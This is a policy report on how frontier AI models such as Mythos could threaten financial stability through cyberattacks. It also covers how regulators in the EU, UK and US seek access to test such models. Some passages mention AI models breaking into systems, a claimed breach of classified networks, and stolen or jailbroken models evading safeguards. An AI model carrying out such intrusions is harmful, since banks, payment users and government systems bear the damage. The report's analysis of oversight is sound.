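Banks cannot install every patch immediately, because regulators expect them to test changes first and old systems often break when something around them changes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats hurried patching as a systemic risk even if AI models never become able to attack well-defended targets reliably. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. If many suppliers do the same, banks will have to test and install far more updates, and some of those updates will cause outages.

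The CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage a faulty update can do. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update to its security software that affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Goldberg (2024), in *CrowdStrike Failure Reveals Thin Line Between Cyberattack and ‘Incident’*. CrowdStrike traced the problem to a defect in the update and ruled out a cyberattack, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CrowdStrike releases initial findings about cause of IT outage* (2024). The European Systemic Risk Board cites estimates that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. OrboGraph's *CrowdStrike Outage*, a supplier's blog post, puts the loss to financial institutions at $1.15 billion, but also cites news reports that many large institutions had no disruption.

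The outage showed that a company few people had heard of could accidentally disrupt banks in many countries at once. It did not become a financial crisis, but it was easier to handle than an attack in one respect, because nobody had timed it to do more harm or was trying to make it worse.

AI also helps defenders. It can detect unusual activity on a network, isolate infected machines and find flaws before criminals do. But the Bank of England explains that finding a flaw is only the start of the defender's work. Staff must then confirm that it matters, find every system that contains it, repair or update those systems, test the result and put it into service. AI may speed up the discovery of flaws much more than the later steps, and any step that still depends on people holds up the whole process.

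Aldasoro and colleagues also expect firms to invest too little in finding and disclosing flaws, because a bank that finds a flaw in common software pays for the search while every other user benefits. Spending more on defence can involve a trade-off between protection (the chance of repelling an attack) and resilience, which Anand, Duley and Gai (2026) model in *Cybersecurity and financial stability*.

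### When a bank cannot send payments

American banks send each other large payments through Fedwire, a system run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They pay out of their reserves, the money they hold at the Federal Reserve, and rely on incoming payments during the day to fund outgoing ones. If an attack left a bank able to receive money but not send it, money would build up there and the banks expecting payment from it would run short.

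This happened on a large scale after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when some banks had to close. According to Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System*, the Federal Reserve made up the shortfall by lending to banks and buying government bonds. The network also depends on very few banks. On an average day in 2018, the five most active banks accounted for close to half of all Fedwire payments, or about $1.4 trillion.

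In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used real payment data to simulate an attack on one of those five banks. In their basic scenario, the bank receives payments as usual but sends none for a whole day, and no other bank changes its behaviour. They counted another bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day were far enough below their usual level. An impaired bank is short of cash but has not necessarily failed. On average, 6% of the other banks became impaired, but these were mostly large and held 38% of the other banks' assets. The published version (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) lowered the share of assets to 31%.

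The working paper then varied the scenario:

- If banks hoard cash by holding back their own payments, the number of impaired banks hardly rises, but the payments they fail to make can exceed two and a half days' worth of US economic output.
- If the attack disables a supplier with several large and medium-sized banks as customers, banks with an average of 60% of all bank assets become impaired.
- If the attack lasts, the average shortfall grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.
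- If the attacker knows the worst date to hit a particular large bank, the impairment is 38% greater than with no such knowledge.

The simulations show where money would get stuck, but they leave out most of what people would do about it, which a real attack shows better. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies an attack lasting several days on a technology company that many US banks used to send payments. The paper does not give the company's name or the dates. The outage happened because the company shut down its own systems to limit the damage.

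On the first day of the attack, banks that used the affected provider sent 33% fewer payments than banks that did not, and 46% less by value. They could still send some payments because Fedwire offers slower, more manual ways to pay, although many were slow to switch. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. The attack disrupted 0.32% of Fedwire payments that day, and would have disrupted 0.7% without the manual routes.

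The shortage spread to banks that had never used the company. They received less money than usual, and the shortfall was larger for banks that normally depended more on the company's customers. Smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on their reserves. These banks mostly avoided passing the shortage on again by paying late in the evening. In the published version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) conclude that the continuity plans of the banks and the company cut the effect by more than half.

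This is the best available evidence on how an attack spreads, and it supports both sides. Money shortages do pass from the victims to other banks. But the actual disruption was tiny compared with the simulations, partly because the biggest banks usually connect to Fedwire directly and did not need the company. An attack on one of those banks or on Fedwire itself would test the financial system much harder, as would an attack in which the manual routes had the same flaw as the normal ones.

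### Loss of confidence

The last premise has the least evidence. Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*, a reprint of a 2024 IMF analysis, reports that there had been no significant "cyber runs", in which depositors rush to withdraw their money after an attack. Smaller US banks did have modest and somewhat persistent withdrawals.

In theory, an attack could make a run either more or less likely. In an ordinary run, depositors hurry because those who withdraw last may not get their money. Eisenbach and colleagues note that depositors have less reason to hurry if an attack has shut down the bank's systems, because nobody can withdraw. But an attack also creates a lot of uncertainty. An intruder may have been inside for months, and other banks with the same software cannot immediately tell whether they are safe. Their customers know even less, and may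 move their money just in case.

Confidence could also fail without a run on deposits. Chang and colleagues cite research by Duffie and Younger, who argue that banks can probably survive a run with emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. However, nonbank firms might refuse to send money through their usual bank, which would still damage the economy.

The European Systemic Risk Board acknowledges that past cyber incidents have stayed contained. Most affected a single institution, but a few had wider effects. In 2023, an attack on one cloud provider caused outages at 60 US credit unions. That November, an attack on the US arm of the Chinese bank ICBC briefly disrupted the market for US government bonds, though neither attack led to a crisis. The Board argues that the system's stability has depended on attacks rarely succeeding, seldom overlapping and being costly to coordinate, and that AI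 models may change all three.

The record is good evidence that banks and central banks can cope with ordinary incidents, but much weaker evidence about rare failures of shared components. In the example of the twenty banks, there is an 82% chance of getting through ten years without an outage, even though each year carries a 2% risk of losing all twenty banks. The chance of getting through thirty years without one is still above 50%.

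An attack would also do more damage when markets are already fragile, and the attacker can choose the timing. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), connected cyber risk with market fragility in his August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) calls cyber risk the most immediate concern about these models. Bailey also warns in the letter that investors have borrowed heavily to buy shares at high prices, which could deepen a fall in the market. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his view that a change in cyber risk could undermine confidence across the whole system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers".

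### How the official analyses differ

| Analysis (2026) | What it adds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian and colleagues, IMF, June | The danger comes from scale; poorer countries run the same software with fewer defences | Security companies' data, Anthropic's documents, AISI's tests, past outages |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, BIS, July | Costs and incentives of attackers and defenders | AISI's tests, counts of flaws and breaches, share prices |
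| European Systemic Risk Board, July | Shrinking time to install fixes; dependence on foreign developers | AISI's tests, developers' reports, three invented scenarios |
| Bank of England, July | Patching as a source of outages; three possible futures | AISI's and METR's tests, suppliers' counts of flaws, a survey of risk perceptions |
| Financial Stability Board, August | A request to governments to manage the release of models | The chair's judgement, in a two-page letter |

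The agreement between these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four longer analyses all rely on AISI's tests and Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview. None of them has data on an AI-driven attack that spread through the financial system. Bailey is also the governor of the Bank of England, and the FSB letter repeats the Bank's phrase about the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk almost word for word. The Bank's survey is independent of Mythos only because it came earlier, when 82% of respondents already named a cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system.

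The analyses disagree most about whether attackers or defenders will gain. The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to come out ahead in the long run. That is a strong claim, given that the Board also notes how little data there is on the models' real-world performance. The Bank of England's forecast fits the evidence better. It depends on how much further the models improve, how soon criminals get them, and how quickly firms adapt. Crisanto and colleagues are calmer still, and conclude that banks need the same defences as before but have to apply them much faster.

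The Bank of England describes three possible outcomes but does not say how likely each is. In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws as fast as attackers can use them, though constant patching still causes outages and banks come to depend on a handful of AI companies. In the middle case, large banks protect themselves well, but a smaller supplier or a telecoms company fails and takes several of them down with it. The worst case requires models to improve quickly, criminals to get hold of them early and firms to react slowly. Known but unrepaired flaws then pile up, and attackers hit several firms and suppliers at once, disrupting payments, trading and settlement. The middle case needs the fewest new assumptions, since the CrowdStrike outage and the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied both involved the failure of a shared supplier.

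The European Systemic Risk Board's scenarios involve different attackers. In one, criminals rob small banks and crypto firms, and customers move their deposits to larger banks, but the payment system keeps working. In another, foreign intelligence services secretly gain lasting access to the computers of large EU banks and central banks and steal information for years. Nothing breaks down, so the harm is espionage and lost business. Only the third scenario resembles the full argument. A hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems at the same time, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals can join in. The Board says the scenarios are illustrations and assigns them no probabilities.

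The Bank of England expects restrictions on the models to give defenders some time, but this helps only if firms and authorities can use it. Bailey asked governments to prioritise the safe release of models, but also told the G20 that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI, as Seers reported for Reuters.

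## What kinds of access a government can ask for

In 2026 officials used "access" for several different requests, and a government that gets one may still lack the others. In early June the European Commission had made only limited progress in getting details of the flaws that Mythos could reveal, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The same week, Anthropic was preparing to let ENISA use the model itself, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. In August the Commission gained a legal power to demand models for testing.

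*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts access by who wants it: governments, independent evaluators, or defenders who fix their own systems. A central bank can belong to more than one of these groups, so sorting requests by what the developer hands over is more useful for financial authorities.

| Request | What the developer hands over | What the authority can do | What it still cannot know |
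|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on flaws | Descriptions of some flaws the model found | Look for those flaws in its own systems and warn firms | What else the model would find |
| Evaluation access | Use of the model for tests, sometimes before release and with fewer safeguards | Measure the model's abilities | How the model would fare against a particular bank |
| Defensive access | Use of the model on the authority's own systems, or only a list of results | Fix flaws in those systems | Whether other flaws remain, and how exposed the banks are |
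| Access for supervised firms | Nothing to the authority; the banks get the model | Ask the banks what they found and fixed | The condition of banks without the model |
| Legal power to inspect | Documents, test logs or the model itself, on demand | Check the developer's claims and, under some laws, order changes | Anything the developer never wrote down or tested |

### Findings, tests and repairs

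A briefing is the easiest request to grant, because the model stays with the developer. If Anthropic tells a central bank that a common database program has a serious flaw, the central bank can check whether it runs that program. But a developer knows only about flaws that its own staff found or that partners reported. If it reports no flaws in a payment program, the program may be sound, or nobody may have checked it. A leak about an unpatched flaw would also help attackers exploit it, so the developer has good reason to wait for a patch before briefing anyone, and by then the flaw is about to become public anyway.

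The usefulness of evaluation access depends heavily on which version of the model the authority gets. A test with the safeguards on mostly measures the safeguards, as GPT-5.5's results on ExploitGym showed. An authority needs results without safeguards to judge what someone who steals or jailbreaks the model could do, and results with them to judge the risk from ordinary customers. An early version may also be weaker than the one in use, as was the version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested.

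Defensive access is the most useful kind for an authority that runs important computers, but it also exposes the authority, because Anthropic's 30-day logs would record its weaknesses. The developer also worries about risks such as theft or misuse of the model. After Anthropic offered ENISA access, the two parties still had to agree on secure arrangements on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

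When banks get the model, their supervisor learns about the model only through them. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* describes a US example from June. The supervisor can then use its ordinary powers. The law firm Linklaters (2026) notes that EU rules already require some financial firms to run penetration tests modelled on real attackers. A supervisor could ask to see what such a test found with the model's help. It would have to read the results carefully, because a bank that reports fifty flaws may have used a better model and looked harder than one that reports five, and so may be safer.

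### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

AISI and CAISI both test models by agreement with the developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones it had renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, which could in principle include a financial agency.

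This access is generous and comes early, when a warning is most useful, but the developer can refuse it. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, for example. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a lack of statutory powers for model access among Britain's gaps (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government had already tabled a remedy in October, a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

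In the United States, requests for access are less distinct from orders than the word "voluntary" suggests. A June executive order set up a voluntary preview of new models for the government. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. Ten days later the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models. A developer negotiating with CAISI knows that the same department can issue such an order. RUSI objects mainly that outsiders cannot see the criteria, whereas the EU's powers are set out in a published law.

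### What the EU can demand

The AI Act covers models such as Claude and GPT, which it calls general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must draw up under the Act and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Because the power concerns the developer's compliance, the Commission could not use it simply to ask which European banks have a particular flaw.

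Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, after it consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. There are two possible grounds:

- The AI Office wants to check compliance, and the information from Article 91 is not enough.
- It wants to investigate "systemic risks at Union level" from one of the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

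Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the panel's alert as a condition for the second ground, but the AI Act's words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office could also act without an alert.

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities, which differs from its meaning in finance. The law firm CMS points out in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the Act's recitals mention offensive cyber capabilities. A model that could stop payments across Europe would probably meet both definitions.

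In July the Commission set out what it can ask for in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The list includes the source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters), the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose limits that seriously impede the evaluation, so it probably could not require the Commission to test hacking skills through a filter that blocks hacking. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging where this is necessary to keep the tests confidential, a right that a central bank using Mythos under Anthropic's normal terms does not have.

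Outside experts can do the testing for the Commission. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months and check the expert's security arrangements.

Some developers have voluntarily promised access of similar depth. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to the same first step. The paper objects that such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

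Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an apparent breach of the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

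In the first known use of these powers, the AI Office only requested information. After the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies.

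Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption for Mythos Preview, which the company had not released publicly. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic sells Fable, which has the same underlying model as Mythos. The exemption is still a serious problem for models that a developer uses only internally, and a warning at that stage would give banks the most time to prepare.

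Even full access leaves gaps. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the law does not compel them to disclose these as decisions. The AI Office also needs people who can test models' hacking skills. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) wants the office to do this testing in-house so it does not have to rely on developers' statements. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives a central bank or bank supervisor the right to test a model or see the Commission's results.

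### Whether financial law reaches an AI developer

Financial supervisors have strong powers over banks and weaker powers over banks' suppliers. Neither set of powers clearly covers a company like Anthropic.

The main EU law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Most of its duties fall on financial firms, which must assess cyber threats and prepare for attacks. Its definition of a technology provider covers any outside company that supplies these firms with software, cloud computing or data analysis, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. That would include an AI developer that sells a model to a bank. However, the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets directly oversee only the providers they designate as critical.

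To choose critical technology providers, the European Supervisory Authorities start with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. They also consider how important and replaceable each provider is, and how many firms depend on it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first 19 designated companies, which include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and SAP, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Linklaters still counted 19 in July 2026. This method suits cloud providers but is a poor way to find restricted models, because a model that only a few organisations can use will appear in few contracts.

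Britain's critical third parties regime is similar. The Treasury designates a supplier, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee it jointly. They can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience and make rules for it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The government says oversight applies only to the systemic services these companies provide to the financial sector.

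In November the Treasury designated five more suppliers as critical third parties, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Pressure to include AI companies is growing. In January a parliamentary committee had called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority later found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

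In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself, with no designation needed. The Act lists mostly clerical work, such as sorting cheques and bookkeeping, but also covers "similar functions". An AI model that screens a bank's payments could well count as a similar function, but it is less clear whether a model that the bank uses to write marketing emails would.

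US supervisors have started with the banks. The Financial Express reports that during routine examinations, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have asked banks how they use AI vendors and whether they can shut the systems down. The Daily Record (2026) adds that regulators ask how banks make sure that vendors and their subcontractors meet the banks' standards and, according to one source, what exit plans the banks have.

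All three regimes treat the developer as a supplier. If a bank uses Claude to screen payments, its supervisor has good reason to ask what would happen if Claude went down, Anthropic changed the model or an intruder stole the bank's data. These laws can help the supervisor get answers, at least from the bank. None of them clearly lets the supervisor demand access to Mythos to find out whether criminals could use it to break into that bank. The laws do not apply to a developer that sells nothing to financial firms, no matter how dangerous its model is to banks.

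The AI Act partly fills this gap in the EU, but it gives the power to the Commission rather than financial supervisors. In Britain and the United States, testing a model for its danger to banks still depends largely on the developer's agreement.

### Three hard cases

The Bank of England runs CHAPS, the system for large payments in sterling, and also supervises the banks that use it. As the operator of CHAPS, it can ask for defensive access. As a supervisor, it may also want the banks to have the model, and it needs evaluation results to judge how urgent the threat is. Permission for defensive access covers neither of these. The two roles can also conflict. If the Bank's engineers find a flaw in software that the banks also use, and its supervisors then criticise a bank for having that flaw, the developer may object that the Bank has used a licence meant for repairing its own system to inspect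 other firms.

A private payment operator has the same technical need but no public powers. For example, The Clearing House, a company owned by big banks, runs CHIPS, a large American payment network. An outage there could leave banks short of money, much as an outage at Fedwire could. For defensive access, then, whether the owner is a public body matters much less than who owns the system and how much depends on it. The operator's supervisor can support its application but will learn only what the operator reports. The operator may also need its suppliers' consent, because Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own code and infrastructure.

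Developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, according to RUSI. Their reluctance makes sense, since the office can use its test results to seek a model's withdrawal, and OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests even though they had volunteered documents. But a developer that refuses a formal demand risks a fine. Under Article 93, a developer can also propose its own measures to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

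ENISA cannot fine an AI developer, and it received Mythos 5 by agreement with Anthropic. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was testing the model. Developers may be more willing to give access to bodies that cannot punish them. But the prospect of a legal demand may have helped the voluntary talks. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission had said before its powers took effect that it would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once they did.

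## How American financial authorities sought access

The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned the largest American banks about Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Neither agency had access to the model. Several of the banks had access within two weeks, while the Fed was still asking for it in July.

### The meeting on 7 April

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, called bank chief executives to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. It named five of those summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not come, according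 to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. Regulators class all the banks summoned as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could endanger the wider financial system. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders.

The guest list and nearly everything reported about the conversation come from unnamed people, and the accounts differ in emphasis. Bloomberg first reported that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. A week later, Bloomberg reported that the two officials had urged the banks to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems (reprinted in the Miami Herald as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*). Security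 Boulevard's *Anthropic Mythos AI Model Strikes Fear in Trump Administration, U.S. Banks* (2026) cites a New York Times account in which Bessent said that deploying Mythos Preview could put customers' sensitive data at risk. He may have meant deployment by hackers or by the banks. Even if he meant the banks, the accounts are compatible, since he could have told them to use the model carefully.

Two officials have discussed the meeting on the record. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, and Hassett gave no details of an agreement. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later confirmed that Bessent and Powell had gathered the largest banks to discuss Mythos and its implications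 for cybersecurity, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The meeting and its subject are therefore confirmed, but what the officials advised is not.

Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk rather than the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic. That reading fits with *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026), which reported in June that banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money, and that warnings about the Fed's payment systems had helped draw Bessent into AI policy. The examples Anthropic published in April were less specific to finance. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

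### The banks that got the model

JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named as a partner. In *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) found that four more banks had access by 21 April.

| Bank | Access to Mythos Preview | How this became known |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | From the launch on 7 April | Anthropic's announcement |
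| Bank of America | From the launch, with internal testing | An unnamed source |
| Morgan Stanley | By the week of 13 April | Ted Pick, on an earnings call |
| Goldman Sachs | By the week of 13 April | David Solomon, on an earnings call |
| Citigroup | By 21 April, for internal tests | An unnamed source |

The list does not include Wells Fargo, although Bessent and Powell had summoned its chief executive. There is little evidence that the meeting got the other banks their access. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations that it did not name, and some of the banks may have been among them from the start. Pick and Solomon said that they had the model but did not say when they received it.

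Banks without access soon complained. Some asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage and whether more firms should have the model. A source told Sims and colleagues that the question would probably reach the Treasury. Bowman said that "banks of all sizes" had expressed concern about access, but she did not say how many had done so or what they had asked for. The June executive order later promised a route to new models for small banks, which had initially been left out.

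### The Treasury's own request

A week after the meeting, the Treasury was seeking access to the model. Its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, wanted to use it defensively, to search for vulnerabilities, and hoped to have access within days, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on one source. Corcos had also told the department's cybersecurity staff to prepare for threats from powerful AI systems.

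On the same day, 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent an email headed "Mythos Model Access" to officials at the Treasury and other cabinet departments. He wrote that OMB, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, was working on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version" to agencies. He did not promise access, give a date or say how the model would be modified. A version that refused to write exploits, for instance, might have found flaws without being able to show which ones mattered.

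Three days later an OMB spokesperson played down the email, saying "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). The Treasury was still negotiating on 21 April, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

In June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised Bessent for doing little more than meeting the banks and asking for the model. In her letter, she called for stronger bank supervision and a reversal of staff cuts at the agencies responsible for cybersecurity (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She put eight questions to the Treasury but did not ask whether its request had succeeded. The outcome still does not appear to be public.

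The Treasury had good reason to look for flaws. In November hackers broke into its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that the bureau took systems offline and gave affected financial institutions more time to file. The bureau has not disclosed what information the attackers may have seen. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI, or that Mythos would have found the weakness they used.

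### Which agencies had Mythos

By late April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified systems, was using Mythos Preview, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and helps banks and power companies defend theirs, had received only a briefing on the model's capabilities.

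That was an odd way to distribute a tool meant for defence. CISA scans financial institutions' internet-facing systems on request and advises them on the results, so it could have passed on what it learned to many firms at once. It was also short-staffed, having lost more than a third of its workforce. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

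On 28 April Barbaccia said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026). This seems to contradict the reports about the NSA. He may have meant only civilian agencies, or have regarded the NSA's work as testing.

Accounts of the NSA's results with Mythos differ. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that, according to the general who heads the agency, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The official's version is more plausible, because finding a flaw is only the first step of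 an attack.

CISA finally received full access to Mythos Preview in June, though the White House had not yet set clear rules for its use, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By early July, one of CISA's teams was scanning government code with the model and had found many vulnerabilities, Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported. The sources did not give the severity of the flaws, so their number is hard to interpret. It is also unclear whether the scans covered any Treasury or Fed software.

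Other agencies were still waiting for access. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reports complaints from technology chiefs that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had told them almost nothing. One person described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said that agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the models. Another said that the office had in some cases lobbied for wider access. Both accounts could be right if the office was trying to control access while extending it to agencies it chose.

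Anthropic briefed federal technology chiefs in early May. This suggests that it was at least willing to discuss the model with agencies, and that some of the delay came from the government's side.

### The Pentagon's designation

The White House was dealing with a company that was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In February Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards that stopped its models from being used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously applied to foreign companies suspected of helping spies. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to remove Anthropic's tools from their networks within six months.

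The president's ban on government use of Anthropic mattered more to the Treasury than the Pentagon's designation did, because the ban applied across the government. In March Anthropic won a court order blocking the ban, but in April a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. An agency that wanted Mythos that month was therefore asking for a new product from a supplier the president had recently told it to drop, while the litigation was still unresolved.

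The designation cannot explain the whole pattern of access. The NSA used Mythos even though it belongs to the Defense Department, while the Treasury and CISA, which are outside the department, had to wait. If the designation had been the main obstacle, the opposite would have been more likely. It probably worked less as a legal barrier than as a reason for officials to be cautious, and it made White House approval more important. Agencies with urgent intelligence or military work may have found it easier to get an exception.

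The legal position is unsettled. The law firm HSF Kramer reported in November that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, but that a court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law unconstitutional. The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This argument is stronger for a model that runs part of a payment system than for one that searches code for flaws, because engineers can check each reported flaw before they change anything, although they cannot easily check for flaws the model leaves out.

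### The Fed without Mythos

Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as Fed chair, was asked about models such as Mythos at his Senate confirmation hearing on 21 April. He said the Fed should be forward-looking about their cyber risks, FedScoop reported. Almost three months later, the Fed still did not have access to Mythos.

On 15 July Senator Jack Reed asked Warsh about Mythos at another hearing. Warsh replied, "We are not the deciders as to who has access." He said he had told authorities across the government about the vulnerabilities and had asked for access for the Fed and other institutions. He did not want to single out Mythos, and said he was seeking access to a range of new models so that these institutions could protect themselves.

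The testimony attracted little attention until CNBC reported on it six days later, in an article that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The Fed declined to comment, and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC he was surprised by the omission and thought the Fed should at least have had a chance to evaluate the technology.

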